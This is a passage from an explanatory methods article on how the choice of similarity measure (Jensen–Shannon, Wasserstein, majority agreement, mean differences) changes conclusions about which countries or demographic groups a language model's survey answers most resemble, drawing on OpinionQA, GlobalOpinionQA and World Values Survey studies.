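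A country's score is the average, over all the questions, of one minus the Jensen–Shannon distance between the model's distribution of answers and the country's. The model's distribution comes from the probabilities it gives to the answer options.

Durmus and colleagues tested one Anthropic model, which had learned to be helpful from human ratings of its answers and to be honest and harmless from a written list of principles. By default, its answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. They think this is probably because most of the training text and human feedback was in English, and North Americans provided most of the feedback. The pattern appeared even though some of the written principles encouraged the model to consider perspectives from outside the United States. The amount of training on human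 feedback did not strongly affect which populations the model resembled. Asking the questions in Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not make the model's answers more similar to those of people who speak those languages.

The model often concentrated its probability on one answer far more than any country's respondents did. When asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy is more important, it assigned "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%. Among respondents, 41.2% of Americans, 48.67% of Turks and 83.08% of Russians chose that answer.

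If a model is so certain that it puts all its probability on one option, its Jensen–Shannon distance from a country depends only on the share of people who chose that option, not on how the others divided among the remaining answers. A model that always answered "a fair amount" in the worked example would be nearest to V, where 34% gave that answer. It would be furthest from X, where 10% did, even though most of X's other respondents chose the neighbouring answer, "a great deal". On questions where the model is nearly certain, the GlobalOpinionQA score therefore comes close to ranking countries by the share of people who chose the model's most probable answer.

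### Does the choice of measure matter?

Durmus and colleagues write that their method is "agnostic to the specific metric used". Any similarity measure with values between 0 and 1 can replace the Jensen–Shannon term, and the averaging works as before, but the results can change. In the worked example, replacing one measure with the other moves X from last place to first, even though all the answers stay the same.

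The choice of measure also changes the size of the score. Y scores 0.562 with the Jensen–Shannon distance in base 2 and 0.733 with the Wasserstein distance on the same shares. So a model that scores 0.7 on GlobalOpinionQA and 0.8 on OpinionQA hasn't necessarily matched Americans better than it matched the world.

The broad finding about countries may well hold under a different measure. Liu and colleagues used the Wasserstein distance and also found the United States at the top of the ranking for DeepSeek-R1. This is only indirect support, since they also used different models and a different way of getting answers. A direct test would score the same answers with both measures, without querying the model again.

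### The case for ignoring order, and the reply

Measures that ignore order can be used for questions whose answer options have no natural order. They also don't require a decision about how far apart to place the options, which affected the Wasserstein ranking in the worked example.

The third advantage is that "don't know" can stay in the comparison. Durmus and colleagues let the model choose "don't know" in some questions and a combined "DK/Refused" in others. Merzlyakova and colleagues keep "Refused" when they compute the Jensen–Shannon distance but drop it for the Wasserstein distance. Keeping such answers makes sense because a public in which a third of people have no opinion differs from one in which everybody has one.

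This third advantage has a serious drawback, however, because the measure is sensitive to small shares. Suppose 5% of a country's respondents say "don't know", the model never does, and the two otherwise divide their answers in the same proportions. The Jensen–Shannon distance in base 2 is then 0.160, so the score cannot exceed 0.840. If 20% say "don't know", the highest possible score is 0.671. A country may therefore rank low because its people more often decline to give an opinion, even if those who do give one agree with the model. The position of a non-answer among the options also matters. In tests by Merzlyakova and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was consistently furthest from the human answers when "Refused" came first. Comparing the rates of "don't know" separately from the remaining answers would distinguish differences in how often an opinion is given from differences in the opinions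 themselves.

However, these measures also make an assumption about spacing. Total variation treats every two different answers as equally far apart, so replacing "agree strongly" with "agree" is as large a change as replacing it with "disagree strongly". The Jensen–Shannon distance ignores closeness in the same way. On a scale from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", treating all answers as equally far apart is less plausible than assuming equal steps between neighbouring answers.

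The problem is worse on longer scales. If a model always answers 5 on a ten-point question and a group always answers 6, their similarity score is 0.889 with the Wasserstein distance but 0 with the Jensen–Shannon distance in base 2. The Jensen–Shannon score would also be 0 if the model always answered 1 and the group always answered 10.

In the example, the Wasserstein distance also produces the ranking Y, V, Z, X when the gap between "a great deal" and "a fair amount" is twice as wide as the others. A researcher might have reason to believe the gap is that wide. But someone who trusts the order and doubts the spacing would do better to try several spacings than to discard the order, because the questionnaire supplies the order but not the spacing.

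### Choosing the measure by type of question

A study can use one measure for ordered questions and another for unordered ones. In an early example, *Group Preference Optimization*, Zhao, Dang and Grover (2023) chose the measure by dataset. They trained a small add-on network to predict a group's preferences from a few of its answers. To evaluate the predictions, they used the Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA, whose answers they describe as ordinal, and the Jensen–Shannon distance on GlobalOpinionQA, whose answers they say are often not ordinal.

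Many OpinionQA questions have answers with no proper order, and GlobalOpinionQA contains ordinary agree–disagree scales, so neither dataset is entirely ordered or unordered. Using a different measure for each dataset also makes results hard to compare. Zhao and colleagues report an average improvement over the best alternative of 7.1% for 22 American groups and 8.4% for 14 countries, but these percentages come from different measures, so they do not show that the method worked better for countries.

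Yang also reports one measure per dataset. The study examines reward models, which score possible answers to guide the training of language models. Yang used the Jensen–Shannon distance for PRISM, a collection of conversations in which people from many backgrounds gave feedback on models' replies. Alignment with the respondents as a whole ranged from 0.732 to 0.930 across reward models. These scores can be compared with each other within PRISM, but not with Wasserstein scores from OpinionQA.

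Williams and colleagues choose a measure for each question, which is more accurate but requires deciding which questions have ordered answers. *Reading Between the Tokens* treats education as unordered, although most people would say that levels of schooling have an order. A study that uses both measures should therefore list the questions it treated as ordered.

*Reading Between the Tokens* offers a useful way to handle the difference in scale. It compares two methods of estimating the make-up of each party's voters, one based on a model's output probabilities and the other on its internal activity, and reports the percentage of traits on which each method's estimate is closer to the election survey. Both estimates for a trait are scored with the same measure, so it doesn't matter that Jensen–Shannon distances tend to be higher than Wasserstein distances. A researcher could compare two countries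 in the same way, by counting the questions on which each is closer to the model. The drawback is that this count ignores how much closer one is than the other.

### Combining two measures

Merzlyakova and colleagues compute both measures for every question and also report a composite,

D_α = α · W + (1 − α) · JSdist,

where W is the normalised Wasserstein distance, JSdist is the Jensen–Shannon distance and α is 0.5. Both parts lie between 0 and 1, so the composite does too.

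The Jensen–Shannon part can influence the composite more than the Wasserstein part even when the two have equal weights. In the worked example, the Jensen–Shannon distances range from 0.438 to 0.604, twice the spread of the normalised Wasserstein distances. The composite is 0.352 for Y, 0.366 for both V and Z, and 0.402 for X, so Y ranks first and X last, as they do under the Jensen–Shannon distance alone. When Merzlyakova and colleagues had models answer in free text, the Jensen–Shannon part made up roughly two thirds of the composite.

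The nearest group changes with the weights. It is Y until the Wasserstein distance has about 65% of the weight, and X from about 76%. Between those points it is Z, which neither measure alone ranks first. At 70%, for example, the composite is 0.313 for Z, 0.318 for Y and 0.321 for X. The survey provides no basis for choosing the weight, so using a composite means picking one of infinitely many weightings instead of one of two measures.

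A composite can also hide a disagreement between the two distances. Merzlyakova and colleagues report both distances and the composite for the free-text test, which used 158 OpinionQA questions related to gender. Mistral 7B was closer than Llama 3.1 8B to the American public by the Wasserstein distance (0.249 against 0.272), but Llama was closer by the Jensen–Shannon distance (0.475 against 0.508). For each distance, the two models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. The composites were 0.379 for Mistral and 0.373 for Llama, with overlapping intervals, so the models appear tied. The distances' different treatment of order may not explain the whole reversal, because replies that refused or matched no option counted as "Refused", and only the Jensen–Shannon distance includes that category.

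## Majority answers and means, and how often the measures disagree

The Wasserstein and Jensen–Shannon distances compare whole distributions. Many studies use simpler measures, checking whether the model gives the same answer as most people or subtracting one average from another. Libovický lists 25 studies that put survey questions to language models, and for 16 of them he names a measure of similarity to human answers. Five of the 16 counted matching answers, five took squared or absolute differences between scores, and only four used a distance between distributions. Of the other two, one used a correlation and the other an index from population genetics.

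### Matching the most common answer

Majority-answer agreement is the share of questions on which the model's top answer is also the group's:

Agreement(M, G) = (1/n) · Σ [top answer of D_M(q) = top answer of D_G(q)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the two answers are the same and as 0 if they differ. Researchers usually call this accuracy, as if the group's most common answer were the correct one.

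In the worked example, the model's top answer is "a fair amount". The most common answer is "a great deal" in X and Z, and "not at all" in Y. In V, 34% chose "a fair amount" and 33% chose each of the next two options, so only V shares the model's top answer. V scores 1 and the other groups score 0, although V is the furthest from the model by Wasserstein distance.

Real surveys contain groups like V. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (Cao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the WVS answers from Andorra on interest in politics: 15.16% "very interested", 29.02% "somewhat interested", 28.31% "not very interested" and 27.51% "not at all interested". The top answer leads by 0.71 percentage points, and with 1,000 respondents, chance alone can shift such a lead by nearly five points. The top answer is "somewhat interested", but 56%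 of the respondents chose one of the two uninterested answers. If the survey had offered only "interested" and "not interested", the majority answer would have been "not interested".

Counting how often a model's answer matches the group's most common answer makes most sense for a model that gives the same answer every time. Such a model cannot reproduce the spread of opinion in a divided group, so its distance from the group depends heavily on how divided the group is. It can still match the group's most common answer, and counting these matches also suits a user who will see only one reply.

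Even then, recording the share of the group that gave the model's answer is more informative than majority agreement. A model that always answered "not very interested" would score 0 for Andorra by majority agreement but 0.283 by this share, out of a possible 0.290, because its answer was almost as common as the top one.

It is also debatable whether the most common answer is the best one for a fixed-answer model to give. The most common answer minimizes total variation, but the group's median answer minimizes Wasserstein distance. In group Y, the most common answer is "not at all", with 45%, and the median is "not much", which only 15% chose. Majority agreement would count a model that always said "not much" as wrong, even though it would be 0.95 steps from Y on average, compared with 1.05 for a model that always said "not at all".

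For a model that does spread its answers, majority agreement discards most of the data. It leaves out the order of the options and the size of the lead, so a group 51% in favour and one 95% in favour get the same result. Groups within one country often share a top answer, and the measure cannot distinguish them on those questions. Cao and colleagues similarly object to scoring models against the majority answer because they think the target should be the full distribution of people's judgments where people disagree substantially.

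### Subtracting averages

The other simple comparison gives each option a number and subtracts the group's average from the model's. To combine questions, researchers often rescale the answers to run from 0 to 1 and average the squared differences:

MSD(M, G) = (1/n) · Σ [(m_M(q) − m_G(q)) / (N_q − 1)]²,

where m_M(q) and m_G(q) are the two averages and N_q is the number of options. Squaring gives large gaps extra weight. A gap of 0.4 on one question adds as much as a gap of 0.1 on 16 questions. The square root in the Jensen–Shannon distance has the opposite effect.

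In the worked example, Z and the model both average 2.15, so the difference in means is zero, even though their answers are distributed very differently.

Averaging answers is easiest to defend when a survey's designers built the scale to be averaged. Reasonable cases include a 1-to-10 scale of agreement with a statement and a questionnaire whose scoring rules already call for averages, such as Hofstede's. Like the ordinary Wasserstein distance, averaging requires ordered options with equal steps between them.

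Averages also need fewer answers from the model. When Libovický sampled answers repeatedly, the mean squared difference settled to within 0.005 of its final value after about 100 samples, while the Kullback–Leibler divergence needed several hundred. Most of the earlier studies he lists drew between one and ten samples.

An average doesn't show how much people disagree. Suppose half of a country answers 1 on a ten-point scale and the other half answers 10. A model that splits its answers evenly between 5 and 6 has the same average, 5.5, but never gives an answer that anyone in the country gave.

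The score also depends on whether a researcher averages the model's answers before or after squaring. If the researcher first squares the gap between each model answer and the group's average, and then takes the mean, the result includes the spread of the model's own answers. Z's score would then be 0.0475 instead of 0. Libovický describes his measure as the squared differences between the scores sampled from the model and the population averages, which fits either order. Researchers should state which order they used.

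### Four measures and four nearest groups

Here are the four measures for the worked example.

| Group | Wasserstein / 3 | Jensen–Shannon distance | Same top answer as the model | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.200 | 0.604 | no | 0.60 |
| Y | 0.267 | 0.438 | no | 0.80 |
| Z | 0.233 | 0.499 | no | 0.00 |
| V | 0.280 | 0.452 | yes | 0.84 |
| **Nearest group** | **X** | **Y** | **V** | **Z** |

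Depending on the measure it used, a paper could truthfully report that the model most resembles any one of the four groups. V, for example, is nearest to the model by one measure and furthest from it by two others.

The example is artificial, with shares that make the measures disagree completely on a single question. The measures should disagree less when averaged over hundreds of questions. How much less has to be tested, and depends partly on how the model spreads its answers.

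### A model that gave the most common answer

Santurkar and colleagues had to distinguish matching a group's most common answer from matching the spread of its answers when they examined OpenAI's text-davinci-003. The model usually put more than 99% of its probability on one option, and its overall match with the American public was poor. They wanted to know whether its opinions were unusual or whether it was giving some group's most common opinion with far too much certainty.

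To find out, they built a "modal" version of each political group by applying temperature to the human answers. Temperature is the setting that sharpens or flattens a model's probabilities. They set it to 0.001, which raises every share to the power of 1,000 before rescaling. In group V, the ratio of 0.34 to 0.33 then becomes about nine trillion to one, so everybody in the modal version of V says "a fair amount". At a temperature of 0.1, V would still be split roughly 40/30/30. Santurkar and colleagues report that their results are fairly robust to the choice of temperature.

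They then computed the alignment score twice on contentious topics, once with each group's real answers and once with the modal version. text-davinci-003's answers seemed to converge on the modal views of liberals and moderates. For example, it gave Joe Biden a 99% approval rating. They write that the model would look highly representative of Democrats if judged by top answers alone, but it was a poor match for the range of opinions Democrats hold. Across all of OpinionQA, text-davinci-003 scored 0.721 with liberals, while ada, a far smaller OpenAI model trained only to predict text, scored 0.798.

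That gap does not show that ada's opinions were closer to those of liberals. If the model in the worked example put all its probability on "a fair amount", its top answer would stay the same, but its Wasserstein score would fall from 0.800 to 0.683 for X and from 0.767 to 0.650 for Z. A model that gave each option 25% would score 0.883 with Z and 0.850 with Y. Unlike majority agreement, measures that compare whole distributions penalise certainty when people are divided and can reward vagueness.

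This result is from 2023, but more recent evidence suggests that later models show the same pattern. Cao and colleagues compared two versions of Meta's Llama 3 8B, a base model and an "Instruct" model that Meta had trained further to follow instructions. They asked each one how someone from a given country would answer WVS questions and measured the probability it gave each option. The base model was closer to the human distributions, with an average similarity (one minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence) of 0.765, compared with 0.613 for the Instruct model. But the Instruct model picked the most common answer more often in most of the eight African countries they examined. Meister and colleagues also found that GPT-4's token probabilities were overconfident.

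These later experiments do not cover the leading models of 2026, and they asked models to imitate groups, whereas Santurkar and colleagues tested default answers. Researchers would need to rerun the modal comparison on the 2026 models to learn whether they still collapse onto one answer by default, and whose answer it is.

### Correlation between two measures

Libovický checked how far two measures, mean squared difference and Kullback–Leibler divergence, agree. He put WVS questions to four small models (Llama 3, Mistral, EuroLLM and Qwen 2.5) in English, German and Czech. Some prompts asked for only a number, and others asked for reasons first. He generated answers both by sampling and by always taking the most likely token, then used both measures to compare them with the answers of six countries.

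Across all these comparisons, the Pearson correlation between the two measures, which reflects how closely their values follow a straight line, was 0.465. The Spearman correlation, which does the same for their ranks, was 0.717. The measures therefore agreed better on which match was closer than on how much closer it was. This is probably because some of Llama 3's divergences were very large, above 4 in one case, and extreme values affect the Spearman correlation less than the Pearson.

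The agreement varied greatly from model to model.

| Model | Pearson | Spearman |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 0.832 | 0.925 |
| EuroLLM | 0.691 | 0.724 |
| Qwen 2.5 | 0.617 | 0.656 |
| Llama 3 | 0.276 | 0.389 |

For Llama 3, the choice of measure could reverse a conclusion about which method brought the model closer to the United States. When the model answered in English with a bare number, switching from the most likely token to sampling reduced the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but increased the Kullback–Leibler divergence from 1.71 to 2.99.

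But these correlations reflect differences between set-ups as well as between countries, and only the differences between countries bear on whom a model resembles. Libovický's detailed results make it possible to hold the set-up fixed. With English prompts and sampling, there are eight combinations of model and prompt. In seven of them, the two measures agree on the nearest country or would agree if one divergence changed by 0.01.

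The exception is Qwen with bare-number answers.

| Qwen 2.5, English | US | Britain | Czechia | Germany | Iran | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared difference | 0.074 | 0.075 | 0.080 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 0.065 |
| Kullback–Leibler divergence | 1.27 | 1.17 | 1.48 | 1.15 | 1.35 | 1.33 |

The first measure places this Chinese model closest to China and furthest from Germany, while the second places it closest to Germany. The model is far from all six countries, and its distances from them are similar, which makes the ranking easy to overturn. Mistral with reasoning was much closer to people, and both measures rank the countries in the same order for it, from the United States and Britain down to China and Iran.

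Agreement between the measures does not prove that the result is sensible. EuroLLM, a model built for European languages, was nearest to Iran on both measures and with both prompts. Libovický had included Iran and China as culturally distant countries to check that the measures worked as expected.

The measures agree far better when comparing groups of people with each other. Libovický also reports distances between the six countries, and the two measures correlate at about 0.94 across the 15 pairs. Six countries are a small sample, but a plausible explanation is that human answer distributions tend to have similar spread, so countries that differ in their averages also differ in their shares. A model can have an ordinary average and a very odd spread, or the reverse. If this is right, a measure that works well for comparing countries may still be unreliable for comparing them with a model.

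### Ranking models that imitate countries

Cao and colleagues scored seven models using both 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon divergence and the normalised Wasserstein distance. They tested the two versions of Llama 3; Vicuna, an older Llama trained further on people's conversations with ChatGPT; and versions of the Chinese model Qwen trained on output from DeepSeek-R1. The human answers came from 65 countries in the seventh wave of the WVS. These are the averages before any special training, with each model's rank in brackets.

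| Model | 1 − Jensen–Shannon (higher is closer) | Wasserstein (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Base | 0.765 (1) | 0.101 (4) |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.754 (2) | 0.095 (1) |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.749 (3) | 0.098 (2) |
| Distilled Qwen 14B | 0.721 (4) | 0.100 (3) |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 0.701 (5) | 0.110 (6) |
| Distilled Qwen 7B | 0.648 (6) | 0.109 (5) |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 0.613 (7) | 0.136 (7) |

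The best model depends on the measure, and Llama 3 Base drops from first to fourth when the measure changes. But the top four models are within 0.006 of each other by the Wasserstein distance, so their order by that measure is uncertain. Llama 3 Instruct is last by a wide margin on both measures.

Cao and colleagues then trained each model on real answer distributions and tested it on questions or countries it had not seen. All seven models improved on both measures. The best model again depended on the measure. Distilled Qwen 14B was best by Jensen–Shannon (0.826, against 0.823 for Llama 3 Instruct), and Llama 3 Instruct was best by Wasserstein (0.067, against 0.075). The evidence that training helps is therefore much stronger than the evidence about which model is best.

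The size of the improvement also depends on the measure. For Llama 3 Instruct, Cao and colleagues report that Jensen–Shannon similarity rose 34.3%, while Wasserstein distance fell by about half, from 0.136 to 0.067.

Majority agreement produced a larger reversal. Before training, Vicuna 7B was closer than Llama 3 Instruct to the human distributions on questions from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys in a sample of ten countries, with a similarity of 0.690 against 0.617. But it gave the most common answer on 36.0% of the questions, compared with 47.2% for Llama. The same reversal appeared in a second set of 11 countries. Llama was better at identifying the leading answer but worse at estimating how many people held the others, as text-davinci-003 had been. After training, Llama was ahead on both measures in both sets of countries.

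### Formats, topics and languages

The choice of measure can also affect whether a change in the test seems to matter. Merzlyakova and colleagues put gender-related OpinionQA questions to three models as multiple choice, as free-text questions and as statements to rate for agreement. Mistral 7B was closest to the American public in the multiple-choice and free-text versions and furthest from it on the agreement scales, while Gemma 3 12B was furthest in the first two and closest on the scales.

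Some of that reversal comes from the calculation. For the agreement scales, Merzlyakova and colleagues averaged the model's rating of each option's statement and rescaled the averages to add up to one. A model that agreed completely with one statement (a rating of 1) and was neutral about three others (0.5 each) would get shares of 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20. The procedure turns a firm opinion into a fairly even distribution, which is often closer to the answers of a divided public. They warn that the smaller distances on these scales are partly a product of this calculation.

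The two distances were also sensitive to different changes. The order of the options and the length of the scale mainly affected where on the scale a model's answers fell, which changes the Wasserstein distance. The Jensen–Shannon distance stayed about the same between multiple choice and free text for Gemma and Llama. Asking for reasons in the free-text version improved the Jensen–Shannon distance more than the Wasserstein distance. A researcher using only one distance could therefore call a model robust to a change that would have affected the other.

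Conclusions about topics can also depend on the measure. *Mind the Gap* (Shankar, S P and colleagues, 2026) compared models with Pew surveys from 12 countries and territories in Asia and concluded that models consistently fail to represent religious opinion. The Wasserstein alignment score was lower on religious questions than on non-religious ones, falling from 95.2% to 90.2% for GPT-4o-Mini and from 94.6% to 89.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But the Jensen–Shannon divergence was almost unchanged for GPT-4o-Mini (lower by 0.004) and slightly better for Gemini (lower by 0.018). The Hellinger distance rose by 0.008 for GPT-4o-Mini and fell by 0.019 for Gemini. Of the three measures, only the Wasserstein score shows a decline for both models, and it is not one of the two measures that Shankar and colleagues call primary.

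The number of answer options might explain the difference, though Shankar and colleagues do not test this. If 20% of a model's answers are one option away from where they should be, the normalised Wasserstein distance is 0.20 on a yes-or-no question and 0.067 on a four-point scale. Measures that ignore the order of the options give the same value in both cases. The Wasserstein score would therefore be lower on religious questions if they tended to offer fewer options, even if the model's errors were no larger.

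The comparison group also matters. The figures of 95.2% and 94.6% for non-religious questions are the same as those reported for questions on government and politics. GPT-4o-Mini scored lower on demographic questions (88.8%) than on religion (90.2%), and Gemini scored slightly lower on the remaining non-religious questions (89.5%) than on religion (89.9%). These scores do not support the paper's statement that religious questions scored lowest. Its separate tests for religious stereotypes are better evidence of a problem, but they do not measure resemblance to public opinion.

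Shankar and colleagues also tested whether asking in a local language helps.

| Model and language | Jensen–Shannon, English to local | Hellinger, English to local |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, Sinhala (Sri Lanka) | 0.47 to 0.32 | 0.49 to 0.47 |
| Llama 3.2 1B, Chinese (Taiwan) | 0.88 to 0.81 | 0.86 to 0.86 |
| Mistral 7B, Korean (South Korea) | 0.53 to 0.48 | 0.48 to 0.48 |

The local language helped all three models when measured by the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but when measured by the Hellinger distance, it helped one slightly and made no difference to the others. Part of this contrast arises because only the Hellinger formula ends in a square root. If every question had the average value, taking the square root of the Jensen–Shannon divergence would reduce Gemma's improvement from about a third to about 17%. Its Hellinger distance improved by only 4%, so the choice of measure still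 affects how much the local language appears to help.

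## From question scores to a ranking of groups

Under any similarity measure, a claim such as "the model is closest to liberals" rests on an average over hundreds of questions. It therefore depends on which questions the survey asked and whether the closest group's lead is large enough to be meaningful.

### Every question counts the same

The usual alignment score gives each of the n questions a weight of 1/n. A topic's total weight is therefore proportional to its number of questions, which depends on which polls the researchers picked. OpinionQA's polls typically contain about 100 questions each, so adding another poll on guns would add roughly 100 questions about guns to the score.

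Suppose a model scores 0.80 with liberals and 0.74 with conservatives on politics, but 0.60 and 0.72 on religion. If scores are averaged over all questions, liberals rank first when religion makes up less than a third of the questions and conservatives rank first when it makes up more, even though the model's answers are the same.

In OpinionQA, OpenAI's text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on topics such as religion. To see how common such switches are, Santurkar and colleagues sorted the questions into 23 broad topics. For each model and each trait, such as income or ideology, they found the nearest group with all topics weighted equally, then calculated the share of topics on which that group was also nearest. Averaged over the traits, this consistency score runs from 0.388 for text-ada-001 to 0.622 for ada. For text-davinci-003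 it is 0.575, so on average the nearest group on a topic differed from the overall nearest group for more than four topics in ten.

These scores may make the models look more erratic than they are. A switch from "liberal" to "very liberal" counts as much as a switch to "very conservative". When two neighbouring income brackets are almost equally close to a model, a few questions can decide which one ranks first on a topic. The scores also need a baseline, since chance alone would produce agreement about half the time on a trait with two groups. Still, they show that "closest to group Y" usually describes an average over topics, with different groups closest to the model on different topics.

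Equally weighted questions don't all influence the ranking equally. If two groups answer a question identically, the model is equally far from both, so including the question only brings their average scores closer together. A gap of 0.06 over a whole questionnaire could be a gap of 0.18 on the third of the questions where the groups differ. Gaps from a general questionnaire are therefore hard to compare with gaps from a set of contentious questions.

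A simple check is to leave out one topic at a time and see whether the top-ranked group changes. This check requires no new answers from the model.

### Does closeness on some issues predict closeness on others?

The mix of topics would matter less if groups that agree on one set of issues also agreed on the rest. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, tested this with Hofstede's six cultural dimensions. They used an algorithm to group 65 countries with complete data into clusters by their similarity on all six dimensions. They then repeated the clustering with every possible subset of the dimensions and measured how well each result matched the full one, using an index on which 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the match expected by chance.

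The match was close to chance with only one or two dimensions and rose above 0.8 only when most of the dimensions were included. The choice of dimensions also mattered. For the human data, including the indulgence dimension brought the clusters closer to the full result, and including masculinity moved them away from it.

The figure rises towards 0.8 partly because a subset of five dimensions shares five sixths of its data with the full set. The low end is more informative. Two countries can look alike on individualism and differ on almost everything else, so a model that matches a country on one dimension may not match it on the others.

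Khan and colleagues ran the same analysis on answers from five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and got much the same result. That half of the experiment is less informative about default resemblance because the models were instructed to imitate particular countries. Each model also imitated a different set of 13 countries, so differences between models are mixed with differences between countries. The test also compares clusterings of countries and does not directly check whether a model's nearest country on some questions is its nearest on others. Splitting a questionnaire into random halves and ranking the groups on each half would check that.

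### How large is a gap?

The next table gives some of the OpinionQA scores for ada, which OpenAI trained only to predict text, and text-davinci-003, which it also trained on people's ratings.

| Group | ada | text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.811 | 0.661 |
| Conservative | 0.810 | 0.683 |
| Moderate | 0.822 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.798 | 0.721 |
| Very liberal | 0.791 | 0.711 |
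| Income under $30,000 | 0.833 | 0.692 |
| Income $100,000 or more | 0.807 | 0.708 |

For text-davinci-003, liberals score 0.060 higher than the very conservative. On a question with four options, that is 0.18 steps, equivalent to moving 18% of the answers one option further. The richest group scores 0.016 higher than the poorest, equivalent to moving about 5% of the answers by one option. The differences between the two models are larger than either of these gaps, and every group in the table is closer to ada than to text-davinci-003.

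The gaps between countries are wider. When Liu and colleagues questioned DeepSeek-R1 in English, it scored 0.897 with the United States, 0.854 with Germany, 0.817 with China, where the model was made, and 0.786 with Egypt. The gap between the United States and Egypt is 0.112, about a third of a step on a four-point scale.

Whether such a lead is big depends on how far apart the two groups are from each other. The Wasserstein distance obeys the triangle inequality, so

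|W(M, G₁) − W(M, G₂)| ≤ W(G₁, G₂).

One group's lead over another cannot exceed the distance between the two groups. In the worked example, X and Y are 1.40 steps apart and X leads by 0.20, which is 14% of the largest lead possible. If the groups had been only 0.25 apart, the same lead would have been 80% of the maximum, and the model would have been almost wholly on X's side. A small gap in scores can mean either that the model lies between two very different groups or that the groups barely differ. Dividing the lead by the distance between the groups distinguishes these cases, and that distance can be calculated from the existing survey data.

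### Comparing people with people

Santurkar and colleagues scored each of their 60 demographic groups against the American public as a whole and found that every group was closer to the public than any of the nine models was. They also scored pairs of groups against each other on divisive topics, and found that most of the models were about as far from the public as Democrats are from Republicans on climate change.

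Both comparisons are harder on the models than they look. A demographic group is part of the public it is compared with. If the group makes up a share s of the public, its cumulative shares differ from the public's by exactly (1 − s) times their difference from everyone else's, so

W(group, public) = (1 − s) · W(group, everyone else).

A group that makes up half the country has its distance halved, while a model's distance is not reduced at all. The finding still holds, because the reduction is negligible for small groups and they are still closer than every model. The climate comparison sets a model's average distance over the whole questionnaire beside the distance between two parties on one topic. It conveys the size of the average, but it does not mean that the models disagree with Americans on any topic as sharply as the parties disagree about the climate.

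Khan and colleagues made a similar comparison across countries, using models told to imitate a country. They used 180 four-point questions from GlobalOpinionQA and the answers of people in 15 countries. With a prompt from earlier research, the average distance between models and people was 6.14 times the average distance between the people of different countries. It fell to 1.94 times with a prompt that software had optimised on example answers. On average, then, another country would have been a better stand-in for a country than a model told to imitate it. It is unclear how much of this is due to a difference of opinion, because the models answered at temperature 0, where they tend to pick the same option every time.

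### The average human as a comparison point

Some countries are easier to resemble than others, because their answers are close to those of most other countries. Liu and colleagues account for this by averaging people's answer distributions across countries and scoring that average against each country, as if it were another model. They call a model "over-aligned" with a country if it scores higher than the average does for that country, and "under-aligned" if it scores lower.

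The same calculation for the worked example, with the average taken over the four groups, gives these scores.

| Group | Model M | Average of the groups | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0.800 | 0.713 | +0.087 |
| Z | 0.767 | 0.913 | −0.147 |
| Y | 0.733 | 0.820 | −0.087 |
| V | 0.720 | 0.807 | −0.087 |

Group Z has the second-highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score. It is the group closest to the average, so almost any set of answers near the average would score well with it.

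DeepSeek-R1's score with Chile is almost as high as its score with the United States, but the average human scores even higher with Chile than the model does, so the model is under-aligned with Chile. It is also under-aligned with Slovakia and Mongolia, whose high raw scores had surprised the researchers. With the United States, the model and the average human score about the same. DeepSeek-R1 is over-aligned with a few developed countries and under-aligned with most others, including Egypt, Myanmar and Libya. Three of the eight models tested (Aya 23, GPT-3.5 and DeepSeek-V3) did not score higher than the average human for any country.

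This adjustment removes part of the apparent favouritism. The models' scores are higher for countries where the average human's score is higher, so Egypt's low score partly reflects how much Egyptians' answers differ from everyone else's. But DeepSeek-R1 scores lower with Egypt than the average human does, so this difference cannot explain all of Egypt's low score.

The average human is a hard baseline to beat, however, because it blends all the countries. Its distance from any one country is never larger than the blended countries' mean distance from that country. A real country put in the model's place would, on average, also come out as under-aligned, so "under-aligned with most countries" is a weaker criticism than it sounds. Scoring countries against one another is a fairer test, which Liu and colleagues also ran. In their comparison, Jordan, Libya and Egypt are close to each other,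 while Bangladesh, China and Myanmar are far from nearly all the other countries shown, so a model could hardly be close to all six.

More recent models show the same influence of typicality. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026), in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, to estimate how acceptable people in 90 societies find 150 everyday acts, such as kissing or reading a newspaper in a given situation. The estimates were more accurate for more developed societies: error correlated with development at −0.52 to −0.77. But developed societies also tended to have more typical norms, and their ratings varied more from one situation to another. Adjusting for these two properties removed most of the link with development, and in some cases all of it.

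They also asked the models to rate the acts without naming a society. In three of the four models, these default ratings were closer to the model's own estimate for the United States than to its estimate for any other society. In the fourth, the United States was second closest. But when the default ratings were compared with people's actual answers, the United States ranked between 4th and 24th of the 90 societies. A model's default ratings can therefore be much closer to its estimate of Americans' answers than to the answers Americans gave.

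### Small groups look further away

Sampling noise inflates the distances of small groups, and a formula gives the size of the effect. Suppose a model matches a group perfectly, and the survey has n respondents from that group. The average measured difference in cumulative share at each gap between options is then about

0.8 · √[F(j) · (1 − F(j)) / n],

and the Wasserstein distance is the sum of these differences. For a group with Z's distribution, a perfect model would get the following scores on average.

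| Respondents in the group | Average score of a perfect match |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.947 |
| 100 | 0.963 |
| 1,000 | 0.988 |
| 5,000 | 0.995 |

OpinionQA's smallest poll had 2,524 respondents, so a group that makes up 2% of the sample would have about 50. Averaging over many questions does not remove the loss, because the loss has the same sign on every question.

The loss is smaller when the model and the group really differ, because errors then raise the measured difference about as often as they lower it. This can change a ranking even when nobody's opinion has changed. In the example, with 25 respondents in each group, X's average distance from the model rises from 0.60 to 0.70 because X and the model agree exactly at two of the three gaps. Z's distance stays at about 0.70, so X no longer ranks ahead of Z.

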